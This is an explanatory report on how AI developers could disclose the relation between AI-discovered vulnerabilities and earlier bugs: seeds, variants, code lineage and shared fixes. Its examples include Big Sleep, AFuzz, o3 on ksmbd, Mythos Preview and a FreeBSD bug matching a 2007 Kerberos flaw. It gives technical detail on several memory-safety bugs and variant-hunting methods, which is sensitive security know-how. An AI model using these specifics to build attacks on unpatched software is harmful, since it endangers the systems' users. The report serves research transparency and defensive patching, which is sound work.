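# Reporting how close an AI-found vulnerability lies to earlier bugs

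## Seeds, variants and what an AI discovery claim asserts

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker do something the software's owners meant to prevent, such as reading private files or taking control of a machine. The maintainers, who look after the software, fix the flaw by changing the code, and they send the change to users as a patch. Most projects record each change to their code as a commit, with its date, its author and a short message. Anyone who can read a public project's history can therefore look up which commit fixed a bug and what the code looked like just before the fix.

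A publicly known vulnerability usually has a CVE identifier, a catalogue number such as CVE-2014-9665 in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) points out that these records form a detailed trail. The CVE entry describes the affected behaviour and severity, an attached weakness label gives the general type of mistake, and the fixing commit usually shows the code-level repair.

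AI developers now publish their own discovery claims in blog posts and in system cards, the documents that accompany a model and report its capabilities, risks and safeguards. The press repeats the larger claims. In October 2026, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had found a major flaw in PHP, the programming language behind a large part of the web. The bug in such a claim may be unlike any published bug, or it may be a near copy of one that maintainers fixed years ago.

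The usual term for a newly found vulnerability, zero-day, does not indicate how close it lies to earlier bugs. Two 2026 publications define the term differently, and neither definition mentions earlier bugs. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) uses it for vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers do not know about, in contrast to N-days, which are already public but which only some users have patched. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), by Google's threat analysts, uses it for vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch was public. A bug that an AI laboratory finds and quietly reports is therefore a zero-day by the first definition, but by Google's only if attackers exploit it before a patch is public.

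Outsiders also have to wait before they can judge for themselves. Under coordinated disclosure, a finder tells the maintainers first and withholds the details while they prepare a fix. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of sharing details after 30 days for critical and high-severity bugs and after 45 days for the rest, or when a patch is released, if that is sooner. Those targets apply to bugs reported from January 2027. Until then, the deadline is 90 days. Full technical details generally follow 30 days after the patch.

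### A bug and its sibling

Suppose a small photo-album program has two functions, one that reads a picture's title from a file and one that reads its caption. Each copies the text into a fixed-size space without checking whether it fits. Text that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker can sometimes exploit this to take control of the program. In 2019 somebody reports the title bug. The maintainers add a length check to the title function and publish a CVE entry, but nobody looks at the caption function. In 2026 an AI developer gives its system the 2019 commit and asks whether the same mistake exists anywhere else, and the system identifies the caption function.

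A seed is the earlier bug, patch or commit from which a search for further bugs starts. The seed here is the 2019 commit. A variant is a bug related to an earlier one by root cause, code pattern or copied code, as the caption bug is to the title bug. Variant analysis is the search for variants starting from a seed.

Security engineers used the terms "seed" and "variant" before language models could do variant analysis. Microsoft's *Vulnerability hunting with Semmle QL part 1* (2018) describes variant analysis as the step after finding a bug's root cause, and recommends patching all the variants together because attackers may exploit any that remain. The abstract of *Variant analysis with QL*, a 2019 PLDI talk, calls the known vulnerabilities "seeds", and GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* defines the technique in the same terms.

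A variant can share no code with the earlier bug. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair in two separately written tools for training AI models. Both tools let a user name a model file from an untrusted source, then load it in a way that can run instructions hidden in the file. One tool loads the file through direct function calls and the other through an operating system command, so a program that traced only direct calls could miss the second case.

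The nearest prior bug is the publicly known bug most similar to the finding, whether or not the system had access to it. In the photo album example, the title bug is both the seed and the nearest prior bug. The two would differ if the developer had supplied an unrelated commit and the system had moved from there to the captions.

### What "new" can mean

"Our AI found a new vulnerability in the photo album" can assert any of three things:

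- The maintainers did not know of this bug.
- No similar bug was public.
- The system needed no pointer to it.

The claim about the maintainers is true. They did not know that the caption function was unsafe, so the developer can truthfully call the bug new, and a zero-day in Xiao and colleagues' sense. The other two claims are false, because a very similar bug had been public for seven years and the developer had given the system the commit that fixed it.

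Dong and colleagues gave their agents eight known vulnerabilities as references and had them search related projects. They report finding more than 20 "zero-day" vulnerabilities. At the time of writing, maintainers had acknowledged 11, and four had CVE identifiers. The label is fair, since the maintainers of those projects had not known about the vulnerabilities, but every search started from a published bug and was meant to find related ones.

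A system that received no seed might notice the missing check just by reading the caption function, in which case it needed no pointer even though a similar bug was public. Conversely, Google Project Zero's Big Sleep agent started from a supplied commit and found a SQLite bug only loosely related to it. A reader who is told only that a bug is new can't distinguish these cases.

The claim about the maintainers is the easiest to check, because one can ask them. Similarity is harder to judge, because it depends on how broadly one compares bugs. Wu and colleagues found thirteen CVEs in different Python projects that share one pattern, in which outside data reaches a system command without proper cleaning. A fourteenth case would clearly be familiar as an instance of that pattern, though its particular code might not be. If one compares bugs only by their general weakness label, almost every bug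 is familiar.

A capable agent with access to a project's commit history can find an old security fix and work from it. The old bug is then a self-selected seed, because the search started from a known bug even though nobody supplied it. Language models are also trained on a great deal of public code and security writing. A claim that a system found a bug "without a pointer" can therefore mean only that no earlier bug was in the system's context during the search, and confirming even that requires checking the record of the run.

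### Why the relation matters

People read discovery claims as evidence of what a model can do. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they measured the capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by having it search for novel zero-days. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues had published those results in April 2026 in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic reported then that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, so the company withheld the details. That was responsible, but it also prevented outsiders from comparing most of the findings with earlier bugs.

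There are good reasons to think that finding a variant of a known bug is a different achievement from finding an unfamiliar flaw. The Big Sleep team, writing when its agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, considered variant analysis a better fit for the language models of the day than open-ended research. They argued that starting from a previously fixed bug removes much of the ambiguity, because the search begins with a concrete theory that there is probably another bug like it somewhere. Practitioners also separate the two tasks. *Variant Analysis*, an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code from the security firm Trail of Bits, comes with an instruction not to use it for initial discovery.

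Wu and colleagues took on the easier task of searching for repeats of known bugs. They turned 2,710 fixing commits into 1,033 search rules and ran them over 14 programs. Each rule marks places worth checking, and an agent then only has to decide whether a marked place repeats the old mistake. The team reports that this substantially lowers the capability the agent needs, so smaller and cheaper models are enough. The pipeline produced runtime evidence, such as a crash or a memory-error report, for 644 findings. A well-organised search based on old bugs can therefore produce a long list of new ones, but the length of that list is weak evidence of how well the same model would do on newly written software with no history of fixes to learn from.

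Finding a variant can still take skill. Dong and colleagues' pair of training tools required some understanding of what each program was for, and skilled people do variant analysis for a living. But a reader who wants to infer ability from a finding needs to know how much of it came from the earlier bug.

Whether a bug is a variant of an earlier one hardly matters to the people who run the software, because a variant can let an intruder in as easily as an unfamiliar bug can. Two days after the first reports of the PHP flaw, *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) described researchers racing to patch it while details leaked and attempted exploits surged. An administrator deciding that week whether to update a server did not need to know how closely the flaw resembled earlier ones.

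### How often exploited bugs resemble old ones

The best-known counts come from Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days. Its researcher Maddie Stone compared zero-days that attackers had exploited "in the wild", meaning against real targets, with earlier bugs. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone (2021) judged 6 of that year's 24 to be closely related to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Halfway through 2022, Stone (2022) counted at least 9 variants of previously patched bugs among 18 zero-days, including four variants of zero-days exploited in 2021. In *The ups and downs of 0-days*, Stone (2023) put the count for the whole of 2022 at 17 of 41. By then the programme had moved from Project Zero to Google's Threat Analysis Group.

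| Period | Exploited zero-days detected and disclosed | Variants of earlier bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 2022, to 15 June | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% |
| 2022, full year | 41 | 17 | 41% |

Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, thought that only two of the year's 58 exploited zero-days stood out as novel. One of the two stood out for the sophistication of its exploit, the attack built on top of the bug. The bug itself was a classic integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it. A zero-day can therefore be called novel because of its exploit, even when the underlying flaw is of a familiar kind.

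Stone blames many of these repeats on incomplete patches. Stone calls a patch correct if it ends all exploitation of the vulnerability, and comprehensive if it applies the fix everywhere it is needed, including to variants. The photo album's 2019 patch was correct but not comprehensive.

These counts use "variant" for both close and loose relationships between bugs. In WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, the same bug came back. Developers fixed it in 2013, a later change undid the fix in 2016, and attackers exploited it in 2022. Two bugs in FreeType, a library for drawing fonts, are less closely related. Both let image data overflow its space in the same function, but through different arithmetic errors. The 2014 patch added a size check, and the 2020 patch moved that check to before the program shortened the numbers being checked. The connection is looser still for a pair in Chrome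 for Android, where Stone concedes that one could argue the earlier bug was unrelated and only an early sign that the component needed a closer look.

The counts are small and cover only exploitation that somebody detected and disclosed. They reflect bugs that attackers chose for their own purposes, and none measures what AI systems find. A share from 2022 also may not hold for the 90 exploited zero-days that Charrier and colleagues tracked in 2025. Still, the counts give readers a starting expectation. Even the bugs that attackers prize are often closely related to earlier ones, so the label "zero-day" is weak evidence that a finding is unfamiliar.

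### Five things a report could disclose

There appears to be no published standard for stating how an AI-found bug relates to earlier ones. A developer who wanted to do so could give five items:

- The seed: which earlier bug, patch or commit the search started from, and whether a person supplied it or the system selected it. For the photo album, this is the 2019 commit, supplied by the developer.
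- The nearest prior bug, here the title bug. Naming it requires a search of public records, whatever the system did or did not have in front of it.
- The code lineage, meaning the history that connects the two pieces of code, such as a copied file, a fork (a project that split off from another) or a common ancestor. Perhaps the programmer wrote the caption function by copying the title function. The same question arises across projects, as with a bug in the FreeBSD operating system that has a counterpart from 2007.
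- Whether there is a shared fix: would the earlier bug's patch, applied to the corresponding code, also remove the later one? The length check from 2019 would do it.
- A distance grade, a level on an ordered scale. It can state seed distance, how far the finding lies from the seed, or prior-bug distance, how far it lies from the nearest prior bug. Both are short for the caption bug. Had the system found it without any seed, there would be no seed distance to report, and the prior-bug distance would be exactly as short as before.

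## Reporting the seed: what the system was given

People make many choices before an AI system starts looking for bugs. They choose the program, write the instructions, decide how much of the code to show, and decide whether the system can read old commits or search the internet. Any of these choices can lead a search towards a particular bug, so a developer who reports only the seed leaves out much of the help the system had. For the photo album's caption bug, a full seed statement would contain six items:

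- The seed itself, here the 2019 commit, with its hash (the string of letters and digits that identifies a commit) and a note of who chose it. A developer who supplied no seed would write "none supplied".
- The prompt, meaning the instructions to the system, word for word. "Find functions that lack a length check" gives away far more than "find a vulnerability".
- The files or functions that people pointed the system to, and how they picked them.
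- What the system could reach: the project's commit history, the internet, a debugger, a running copy of the program.
- Why people chose the photo album as the target. They may already have suspected that its text handling was weak.
- How many seeds they tried and how many runs they made, including those that found nothing.

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK*, a survey not yet peer reviewed, that published capability claims differ in how much a human contributed. They sort systems on this basis into levels from A0 to A5. At A3 a person prepares each target or steps in when the agent gets stuck. At A4 the agent finishes the job alone on a target it is given, and at A5 it also picks its own targets. A finding counts as discovery only if nobody pointed the system to a candidate.

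A seed is a bug that somebody has already fixed, so it is not a candidate in that sense. It needs its own entry because an agent could presumably reach A4 with or without the 2019 commit in its prompt, and a reader who knew only the level could not tell which.

### Supplied seeds: Big Sleep and AFuzz

The developers of Google's Big Sleep agent named the seed in an early case, a flaw the agent found in 2024 in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google Project Zero explains that the team chose SQLite because competitors in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, had found a bug there earlier that year, and the team wanted to see whether it could find a more serious one. The researchers collected recent commits and removed by hand those that were trivial or changed only documentation. They then gave the agent a commit's message and its diff, which lists the changed lines,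 and asked the agent to look in the current code for related problems that might remain.

The seed in the successful run was commit 1976c3f7, which the team describes as fairly large and non-obvious. The commit changed how SQLite handles certain search conditions on virtual tables, which are tables whose contents a piece of code produces on demand. The agent suspected that SQLite might still mishandle these conditions. It tried to adapt a test that came with the commit, but the test needed an extension that the team's copy of SQLite lacked. So the agent looked for another virtual table and chose one that generates series of numbers.

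The bug was in that table's own code. SQLite uses the value −1 to mark a condition on a row's built-in identifier, but one function treated −1 as an ordinary column number and wrote outside its allotted memory. The team calls the bug "only loosely related" to the changes in the seed commit, and says human researchers often find a different bug from the one they were looking for.

The seed commit directed the agent to the right part of the program, virtual tables and their search conditions. The missing extension may have mattered as much as anything in the commit, since it forced the agent to try other tables. But in other runs the team saw the model go straight to the number-series table, apparently from what it already knew about SQLite. The team had also switched on debug assertions, which stop a program as soon as one of its programmers' expectations fails. One of these assertions checked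 for exactly this mistake, and it is absent from ordinary releases. To judge the finding, readers would need to know about the assertions as well as the commit.

The account omits how many commits the team tried, how many times it ran the agent on each, and how many runs found nothing. These numbers matter because one success from 20 commits would be much more impressive than one from 2,000. The account also describes the request to the agent without quoting the full prompt. The team tried to rediscover the bug by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes, and had no success after 150 hours of processor time. The account does not include how long the agent searched.

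*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) fills most of these gaps for a similar system, AFuzz. Its main target was V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each seed is an old security bug from Chrome's public issue tracker. The first agent collects the bug report, the patch, the reviewers' discussion and any example code that triggers the bug, then writes up the root cause. A second agent searches V8 for places where the same cause could produce another bug. A third tries to trigger each suspected bug, and a fourth checks the result independently.

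AFuzz agents therefore receive much more than the message and diff that Big Sleep had, although "seed supplied" would accurately describe both cases. The extra material lets them search further from the original code. In one seed, a V8 compiler stored a count in a field too small for it, so a large enough count lost its leading digits. AFuzz found the same mistake in a different V8 compiler, where the surrounding code and the way to reach the bug were both different. Park and Yun point out that Big Sleep had found the seed bug. An AI-found bug can thus become the seed for another, and readers can trace that connection only if the report names the seed.

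Park and Yun list the tracker number of the seed that led to each of the 40 V8 bugs AFuzz reported. They had to withhold parts of some bug descriptions, presumably because the fixes were still recent or pending, but they gave the seed numbers for those bugs too. So a developer can sometimes name the seed before it can describe the bug publicly, provided the seed doesn't reveal too much about where the new bug is.

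### How much code the system saw

A known bug can shape a search even if nobody shows it to the model. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes testing OpenAI's o3 model on ksmbd, a component of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan had already found a use-after-free bug there by hand and wanted to know whether o3 could find it too. In a use-after-free, a program releases a piece of memory and later uses it as if it were still valid.

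o3 had no tools, so it worked only with the text it received, which was the code for one network command and the functions it calls, down to three levels. Heelan chose three levels because understanding the known bug required that much code. With some supporting code, the total came to about 3,300 lines. The prompt also included an instruction to look for use-after-free bugs.

In 100 runs, o3 found the known bug eight times. Heelan also counts 66 runs that reported no bug and 28 false alarms. The three figures add up to 102, so either one is slightly off or some runs produced more than one report. He then repeated the experiment with the code for all the commands, about 12,000 lines, and o3 found the known bug in only one of 100 runs. Another report from these runs described a use-after-free that Heelan had not known about, in the code that logs a user off. In both bugs, the code frees the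 same object, the record of the logged-in user.

The known bug was not in the prompt, but it determined which component Heelan tested, which code he included and which type of flaw he asked for. Reporting the seed as "none supplied" would be truthful but would leave out this influence. A reader commented under the post that it was not surprising for the new bug to be related to the one Heelan had been testing for. That seems right, and the reader could see it because Heelan had published his prompts and explained how he picked the code. In a seed statement, the known bug belongs under the code and the choice of target, with a note that it was not in the prompt.

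The two bugs are close, but the same repair would not have fixed both. Heelan had proposed fixing the first bug by clearing the reference to the user record after the program released it. The logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because a second connection could use the record in the short time between its release and the clearing of the reference. He realised his fix was inadequate only when he read o3's report.

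Heelan also says there is little point in picking functions by hand unless one can explain how an automated system would have picked them. Going through a program command by command meets this standard, but the choice of three levels does not quite meet it because it came from knowing where the bug was.

The same test helps with a dispute over Anthropic's Mythos Preview findings. The security company AISLE reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that it isolated the relevant code for the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models that anyone can download. All eight models detected the FreeBSD bug, including one that uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time, tiny by the standards of leading models. Another small model recovered the main steps of a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system. AISLE took this as evidence against the view that a single model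 had changed everything.

How far the results support that depends on how much code was left after the relevant part was isolated. Whoever isolates it must already know where the bug is, and the model benefits from that knowledge. If the photo album has 200 functions, a model that receives all of them has to notice the caption function among 199 others, while a model that receives only the caption function and two of its neighbours just has to decide whether something is wrong with those three, and being asked hints that something is.

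Commenters in a forum thread, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, raised this objection. One compared the test to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw instead of in a haystack. Another counted 18 correct detections out of 18 in AISLE's results, but also 12 false positives out of 18. If models wrongly flag two-thirds of harmless code, they will do very well on snippets that contain a bug, but on the whole photo album they would report the caption bug along with about 130 false alarms.

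AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a later, harder experiment, in which a tool scanned an entire codebase without hand-picked snippets. The tool detected the same FreeBSD bug in repeated tests, again with models as small as 3.6 billion active parameters, and found further FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers confirmed. This experiment tested whether a system can find a bug, rather than whether a model recognises one it is shown. AISLE itself now describes the earlier result as what small models can do when they have the right code and context. AISLE did know that FreeBSD contained the famous bug, but the name of an operating system is a far weaker hint than a few functions.

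In its own search, Anthropic also directed each agent to a small part of the program, which did not require knowing where the bugs were. Carlini and colleagues put Mythos Preview in a container, a sealed-off computing environment, with the program and its source code but no internet connection. In a one-paragraph prompt, they essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. They asked each agent to focus on a different file so that the agents would not all find the same bug.

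Before that, the model had rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet or checks users' logins might get a 5. Agents started on the highest-rated files and worked down the list. At the end, another agent reviewed each report and discarded trivial bugs. The ratings help an agent start on the right file, but this way of rating files works equally well on a program nobody has examined. It requires many runs, most of which find nothing.

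People still chose the projects and concentrated on memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A seed statement should mention both choices. Carlini and colleagues explain that they focused on these bugs because automatic tools can confirm them reliably and their team has long experience with them.

### Seeds the system finds for itself

"None supplied" can be a truthful entry even when the search began with an old bug. The clearest example is in a February 2026 post on Claude Opus 4.6, where Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe how the model found a flaw in Ghostscript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files. They gave Claude a simulated computer with current versions of open-source projects, ordinary utilities, debuggers and fuzzers, but no special instructions for using the tools.

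Claude first tried fuzzing Ghostscript and then reading its code, but neither produced anything useful. It then turned to the project's commit history and soon found an old security-related fix, which served as a self-selected seed. It studied the fix and looked for other places that called the same function and might still have the problem. It found one and confirmed the flaw by constructing a file that crashed the program.

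The same post describes two other findings from the same setup. In OpenSC, which handles smart cards, Claude searched for calls to functions known to be risky and found a place where the program joined several pieces of text without checking that they would fit. That search drew on general knowledge, not a particular earlier bug. In CGIF, a library for GIF images, Claude noticed that the programmers had assumed compressed data would always be smaller than the original, an assumption that the GIF compression method can break in unusual cases.

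Three searches began with the same tools and no supplied seed, but only the Ghostscript search drew on an old fix. The setup alone would not have revealed this difference, but Carlini and colleagues evidently checked the log of the Ghostscript run and reported what they found. By then they had validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities, and they mention looking at past fixes as one of the model's methods. Ghostscript was therefore probably not the only such case, though they don't say how many others there were.

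Readers who tried to follow up on the findings had to work out which change fixed the Ghostscript bug. A message published by Openwall (2026) identifies one that "appears to be" the fix, but that change refers to a bug report that was not public, and no Ghostscript release yet contained it. The fix for the new bug is also a different commit from the old fix that gave Claude its idea. A seed statement would give the hash of the old fix, and the finding record could give both hashes.

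Any of the Mythos Preview agents could have selected its own seed, as Opus 4.6 did with Ghostscript, if it had the project's commit history. Carlini and colleagues say they used the same simple scaffold, the software that starts and directs the agents, as in their earlier bug-finding work. In describing it, they mention each project's source code but not its commit history. Cutting off the internet prevents an agent from looking up bug reports, but a normal copy of an open-source project includes its full history, security fixes included.

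The model may also have learned about an earlier bug in training. Carlini and colleagues prefer to test models on new bugs because a model may remember the solution to an old one. They saw this when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known Linux vulnerabilities and it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. They argue that a zero-day cannot have been in the training data, so its discovery must be genuine. This holds for the bug itself but does not rule out help from a closely related one, since a model can have read about the photo album's title bug and never about the caption bug. They also credit language models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs".

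One search can also mix supplied and self-selected seeds. Park and Yun noticed that AFuzz agents, which already had a reference bug, also consulted V8's commit history. The agents usually read only the newest entries to save space, so the researchers showed the history in random order unless an agent asked otherwise. A bug that AFuzz lists under one seed could therefore come partly from an old commit that an agent happened to see. The entry is still useful, but it records only the seed that people supplied and may be incomplete.

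### How many seeds and how many runs

A developer who tries enough seeds on enough programs will probably find something, so a finding is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Developers have so far differed a good deal in how much they disclose.

| Search | Seeds | Runs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero, SQLite | number unknown | number unknown | one new bug |
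| Heelan, one command's code | none supplied, but a known bug determined the code | 100 | known bug found in 8 runs |
| Heelan, all commands' code | as above | 100 | known bug found in 1 run, and one new bug |
| Carlini and colleagues, OpenBSD | none supplied | about 1,000 | the 27-year-old bug and several dozen other findings |
| Carlini and colleagues, FFmpeg (a video library) | none supplied | several hundred | a 16-year-old bug and several other important ones |
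| Park and Yun, V8 | about 750, from a collection of 3,146 | at least one per seed | 40 bugs, three of them duplicates of known reports |

The 40 bugs on the AFuzz list came from 34 different seeds, so roughly one in every 22 seeds that Park and Yun processed led to a bug on the list. Some seeds led to several bugs, including one that led to three in V8 and one in Firefox's JavaScript engine. If a developer published 40 impressive variants without mentioning the other 700 or so seeds, readers would greatly overestimate how often the system finds a new bug when given an old one.

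A report should count runs separately from seeds, because the same system with the same seed does not always find the same bug. Park and Yun took the seeds behind 21 discoveries and ran each five more times. With their most successful configuration, 32 of the 105 runs found the bug again, and six of the 21 bugs never reappeared. With the least successful, only 7 of 105 runs did. If a developer reports only one success from one seed, the system may have needed one run or twenty, which would reflect different levels of ability.

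The run that found the old OpenBSD bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. The whole search cost just under $20,000, which also covered several dozen other findings. That total is the useful figure for someone who wants to know what it costs to search an operating system with this model.

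Counts also give a rough estimate of how much a seed helps. Park and Yun ran AFuzz with and without reference bugs, on budgets of roughly $1,000 and at three levels of reasoning effort. AFuzz found three, two and four bugs with reference bugs, and one, one and none without them. The agents without seeds had to survey the code for ideas each time, and more of their ideas overlapped with ones they had already explored. Nine bugs against two is a small sample, and removing the reference bugs also removed the agent that analyses them, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the seeds themselves. But the result fits the Big Sleep team's view that an earlier bug makes the search easier.

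The choice of model still mattered when the system was given seeds. When Park and Yun replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with two models that anyone can download, one found a single bug after 27 seeds and the other found none after 100. The second model failed mostly because it could not operate the tools correctly, which has little to do with understanding bugs. Still, a good seed was not enough to make a weak agent successful. The full count lets readers see the effects of both the seed and the model, since it shows how often a given model turned the same kind of starting point into a bug.

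### Seeds from another project

The seed can come from a different program than the one being searched. Park and Yun also used 100 old V8 bugs to search each of two other JavaScript engines, Firefox's SpiderMonkey and Safari's JavaScriptCore. They report five bugs in SpiderMonkey, one of them a duplicate, and 14 in JavaScriptCore. In one V8 seed, a cache meant to speed up reading an object's properties read from the wrong object. AFuzz found the same mistake in a JavaScriptCore cache that works differently. Someone who looked for the seed only in JavaScriptCore's history would not have found it.

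Microsoft publishes only short descriptions of Windows kernel vulnerabilities, so Park and Yun had to write the seeds for that target by hand from the CVE entries. In such a case, readers could not learn from the CVE number alone what the agents received, because the person writing the seed may have added ideas of their own. The developer would have to publish the text of the seed.

Human researchers were naming seeds from other projects before AI agents began searching for vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits' *Stranger Strings*, a 2022 post about a flaw in SQLite, opens with the bug that started the search, a PHP vulnerability the researchers had read about in a blog post. PHP stored the length of a very long text in a number type too small to hold it. This description matches the flaw in PHP's filter_var function that PortSwigger's *Filter bypass flaw is triggered only on very large user input*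 credits to the researcher Jordy Zomer, so that flaw was probably the seed.

The researchers searched for other instances of this mistake and found a few, most of which they considered banal. The interesting one was in the PHP module that connects to SQLite. When they tested it, the program crashed in SQLite, not in PHP. They found a second length calculation there that went wrong for very long texts, in code dating from October 2000. This bug became CVE-2022-35737.

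Trail of Bits reports most of this in a few short paragraphs, including the dull results and the accident that led from one project to the other. Both steps are worth recording, because the researchers reached SQLite by following a crash from a PHP module into the library it calls. A record that gave only the PHP bug as the seed would make the move to SQLite look like an impressive analogy.

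## Reporting code lineage and shared fixes: a FreeBSD bug and its 2007 counterpart

A search that starts without a seed can still find a copy of an old bug. Programmers often copy code, including its bugs, from one project into another. Fixing one copy leaves the others vulnerable until their own maintainers fix them too. A discovery report therefore needs both a seed statement and an account of where the faulty code came from.

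Outsiders can check this part of a report more easily than most other parts, because they can read both programs, their histories and their patches without knowing anything about the model or the data it was given.

### How to trace a piece of code

Suppose the photo album's programmer had copied the file with the title and caption functions from an older slide-show program in 2015. Someone tracing the caption bug would first look for the introducing commit, the one that first added the faulty lines to the project. Version-control software can show which commit last changed each line of a file. That commit may only have adjusted the spacing, so they would have to go back through earlier commits to find where the lines first appeared.

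In the photo album, the file's recorded history begins in 2015, when the programmer added the whole file at once. That date is correct for the photo album, but the code is older, and tracing it further back requires other clues. The commit message may mention the slide-show program. The file may also still carry the original author's copyright notice, because open-source licences usually require people who copy code to keep it. A notice is good evidence of where a file came from, though a particular function in it may have changed a great deal since.

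One can also compare the code itself. Similar structure is weak evidence of copying if both programs follow the same published standard, since the standard may dictate which data they write and in what order. Matches in things the programmer was free to choose, such as the wording of a comment, a variable name or an arbitrary buffer size, are better evidence. When several of these match, copying is the likely explanation.

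### Age and lineage: the FFmpeg flaw

Claims to have found a bug often highlight its age. Carlini and colleagues describe their FFmpeg finding as 16 years old and their FreeBSD finding as 17. Readers can easily mistake these ages for information about code lineage.

The FFmpeg flaw is in the code for H.264, a common video format in which each frame consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. Each entry starts as 65,535, the largest number it can hold, to mean "no slice yet". The counter that numbers the slices has no such limit, so a slice can also be numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats a place that belongs to no slice as part of the current one, and writes outside its memory. Ordinary videos use only a few slices per frame, so nobody would notice the mistake in normal use.

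Carlini and colleagues trace the choice of marker to the 2003 commit that added H.264 to FFmpeg. The mistake became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers refactored the code (reorganised it without intending to change what it does). The bug's age of 16 years is counted from 2010. Counting from 2003 would give 23 years and would also be reasonable. A report should give both commits because they are relevant to different fixes. Undoing the 2010 change would presumably make the mistake harmless again, while a new marker or a limit on the counter would remove it.

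A reader who knows both dates still doesn't know whether other video programs copied the code or whether anyone had reported the same mistake elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues mention no such counterpart for FFmpeg. The FreeBSD bug is almost the same age, but the maintainers of MIT Kerberos fixed a very closely related bug in 2007.

### How to test for a shared fix

Anybody who can build the newer program can test whether two bugs have a shared fix:

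1. Build the program without its own fix and confirm that a test input triggers the bug.
2. Apply the older patch to the corresponding function, changing only names and file paths.
3. Run the test again and see whether the bug has gone.
4. Run the program's ordinary tests to make sure that legitimate use still works.

A report should list every change the old patch needed, because with enough rewriting almost any patch could fix almost any bug. If the two programs have no corresponding function, as with the two separately written training tools that Dong and colleagues compared, the right entry is "not applicable". A patch can also fail to fix a closely related bug. Heelan's proposed repair for one of his two ksmbd bugs would have left the other in place.

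A report should state code lineage and shared fixes separately, because neither proves the other. Two programmers who never saw each other's work can forget the same length check, and the same few lines could repair both programs. Even when one program copied code from the other, they may not share a fix, because the bug may lie in lines that one project added afterwards.

### The same mistake in two programs

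A remote procedure call, or RPC, lets a program on one computer run a function in a program on another. RPCSEC_GSS is a standard for proving who is calling. When a signed message arrives, the receiving program rebuilds the message's header in a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory, to check the signature. The header includes the caller's credential, and the caller sets the credential's length.

FreeBSD does this in the function svc_rpc_gss_validate(). The vulnerable copy that attracted attention is in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the NFS file-sharing server uses it. Carlini found this bug, CVE-2026-4747, with Mythos Preview. In MIT Kerberos, a system for logging in to networks, the function svcauth_gss_validate() does the same job. It contained CVE-2007-3999, which Tenable Network Security discovered. The official record by MITRE (2007) lists Kerberos versions 1.4 through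 1.6.2 as affected.

| | CVE-2007-3999 | CVE-2026-4747 |
|---|---|---|
| Program | MIT Kerberos administration server | FreeBSD kernel and a FreeBSD library |
| Buffer | 128 bytes | 128 bytes |
| Fixed header fields | 8 fields of 4 bytes, 32 in all | 8 fields of 4 bytes, 32 in all |
| Room left for the credential | 96 bytes | 96 bytes |
| Longest credential that reaches the function | 400 bytes | 400 bytes |
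| Largest overflow | 304 bytes | 304 bytes |
| Longest credential after the final patch | 96 bytes | 96 bytes |

In both programs, an earlier step decodes the message and rejects credentials longer than 400 bytes. Each function then copies the credential into the buffer without checking that it fits in the remaining 96 bytes. Both functions do this before verifying the signature, so the caller needs no valid login.

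Both patches refuse a message if its credential is longer than 96 bytes. The FreeBSD developer Mark Johnston (2026), in *rpcsec_gss*, patched both FreeBSD copies of the function to refuse the message if the credential's length in bytes is greater than 128 − 8 × 4, which is 96. The corrected patch from MIT (2007) first rounds the length up to a multiple of four, because RPC messages store data in units of four bytes, and refuses the message if 32 plus the rounded length exceeds 128. The rounding does not change the limit, since 96 is already a multiple of four. A credential of 97 bytes fails MIT's check because it rounds up to 100, and 32 + 100 is 132.

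The two patches differ slightly. MIT's repeats the 400-byte limit from the decoding step, while Johnston's writes a log message and marks the client's session as stale. These differences don't affect which credentials would overflow the buffer.

On this evidence, the two bugs have a shared fix. MIT's check uses the buffer, the credential and a few standard constants, all of which have the same names in FreeBSD's code, so it should port almost unchanged. This verdict rests on reading the two patches, so building and testing the ported check would still be worthwhile, and a developer who has done so should report it.

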